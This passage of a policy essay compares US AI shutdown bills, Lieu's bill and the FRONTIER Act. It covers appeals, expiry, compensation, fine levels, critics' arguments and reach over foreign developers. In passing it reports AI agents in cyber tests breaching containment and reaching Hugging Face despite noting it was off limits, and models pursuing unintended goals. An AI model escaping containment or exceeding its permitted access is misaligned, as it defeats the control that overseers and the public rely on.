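Lieu's bill is too narrow for lab leaks, and it is so loose for commercial products that an official who wanted to punish a company could easily find a pretext. A "loss-of-control scenario" can be any case in which a released model pursues a goal nobody intended, and models do that fairly often in small ways. The response must be proportionate, and the Secretary must explain it to Congress. But the company's first appeal goes back to the Secretary who gave the order, and it fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The order also has no expiry date.

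The FRONTIER Act has better protections. The Secretary must show the company the evidence and justify the order at a hearing, where the Secretary bears the burden of proof, and every order lapses unless the Secretary renews or replaces it. The protections are weakest at the provisional stage, because no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary made it final, except on constitutional claims. Even if the company asked for a hearing at once, the order could last up to 37 days, with 30 for the ruling and seven more before it lapsed. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so an official could impose a very similar one without any judge having to examine whether the danger was real.

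Lieu's bill does the opposite, allowing review by an appeals court from the start but setting no time limit on orders. Congress could combine the two approaches by making orders expire quickly and letting a judge review them in the first week, while they remain in force. An emergency order has to take effect before the dispute is settled, but a week should be enough for a judge to see whether there is any evidence for it at all.

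Lieu's bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order. A company that only just qualified, with $500 million a year from its model, would lose about $25 million in an 18-day shutdown:

$500 million × 18/365 ≈ $25 million

A mistaken shutdown would lose money for the laboratory and its customers. Requiring compensation for mistaken orders would make officials more careful, though it might also make them hesitate in a real emergency. Limiting compensation to orders that a court finds had no reasonable basis would prevent most of that hesitation.

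For the largest companies the fines raise the reverse concern. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from a model would lose more revenue by switching it off than by paying:

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

Few companies would openly defy an order just because they could afford the penalty. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, and defying a judge is much more serious than paying a regulator. Still, a fixed penalty is the weakest deterrent for the companies with the most capable models. The EU avoids this problem by basing fines on a percentage of turnover, and the FRONTIER Act avoids it with the threat of prosecution.

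### The case against any mandate

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the July agents did what they were directed to do and found security flaws along the way. He thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law promptly against an intrusion, and much more likely to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. He also expects companies to treat a legal minimum as the target, producing "a sort of false baseline of safety", when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

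His point about speed is sound, and the June order supports his point about misuse. His argument about competition is weaker. Before July, companies were free to compete on how well they contained their own tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic both contained theirs badly, partly because customers could not tell good containment from bad. His description of the breach also omits that the agents often wrote that Hugging Face was off limits.

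Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the tools that analyse prescriptions. The cost and revenue tests in Lieu's bill largely resolve this, since a company selling prescription software would rarely earn $500 million from it. But the doctor's software might depend on a model that an official had switched off, so the provision about moving services to an earlier version should be a requirement.

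President Trump calls the fears about AI a hoax, and his other objection is the race with China. Delay is a disadvantage if a rival is close behind, but requiring a company to maintain an off switch slows it very little until somebody uses the switch. The competition argument therefore applies much more strongly to a pause in development than to these bills. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports Lieu's bill, compares an off switch to good brakes, which let a car go faster. He argues that customers will trust AI with more if they know someone can stop it.

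Trump's position is also awkward because his own Commerce Department shut down Fable 5. If Congress passes nothing, the government will still have the power it used in June, with no agreed standard for using it. Opponents who fear political abuse therefore have a reason to want a law that replaces this improvised power, as the FRONTIER Act would. Lieu's bill would instead add a new power and leave the old one in place.

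### The case that the bills do too little

Some supporters consider a kill switch a first step. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, endorsed Lieu's bill but said that more work was needed on the risk of human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI outright. If he is right about the danger, a power to act after an incident is the wrong tool, because the first serious incident might be irreversible.

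Fathom makes a more practical version of this complaint about the FRONTIER Act and wants the government to be able to push a company to fix gaps in its safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. The July breach is a good example. When OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, nobody could have called the recent takeover of its package service an imminent risk of 50 deaths. An inspector who could delay the restart for a week might have done more good than a Secretary who could shut the company down.

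The bills also do almost nothing about open-weight models, although Lieu's would tell the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available.

The public favors stronger controls on AI than Congress has adopted. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and few people would tell a pollster that they opposed an off switch, so the figure is weak evidence of support for giving any particular official that power. In a separate Politico poll, cited by Klaassen and Frazier, half of American adults thought AI development should pause. A pause would go well beyond any of these bills.

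### Developers in other countries

Lieu's definitions do not limit his bill to American companies. A Chinese developer that earned $500 million from a hosted model would meet them, and the Secretary could investigate abroad where the law allowed. The FRONTIER Act would apply to any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce. In practice, an American fine threatens only companies with property or customers in the United States. A company with neither could ignore an order, and its own government might instruct it to do so.

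Ordering the shutdown of an open-weight model is even harder. Lieu's bill would apply to an American cloud company hosting China's GLM-5.2 only if the company earned $500 million from the model.

Export controls let the United States keep its own models from foreigners, as it did in June, but give it no power over a model trained in Shanghai on computers already there.

The EU's power is the only one now in force that regularly reaches foreign developers, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and many want European customers. But the Commission can only close the EU market to them. If a model escaped from a laboratory in a country that refused to act, no official elsewhere could lawfully order the laboratory to switch it off. Other governments would have to persuade that country's government to give the order.
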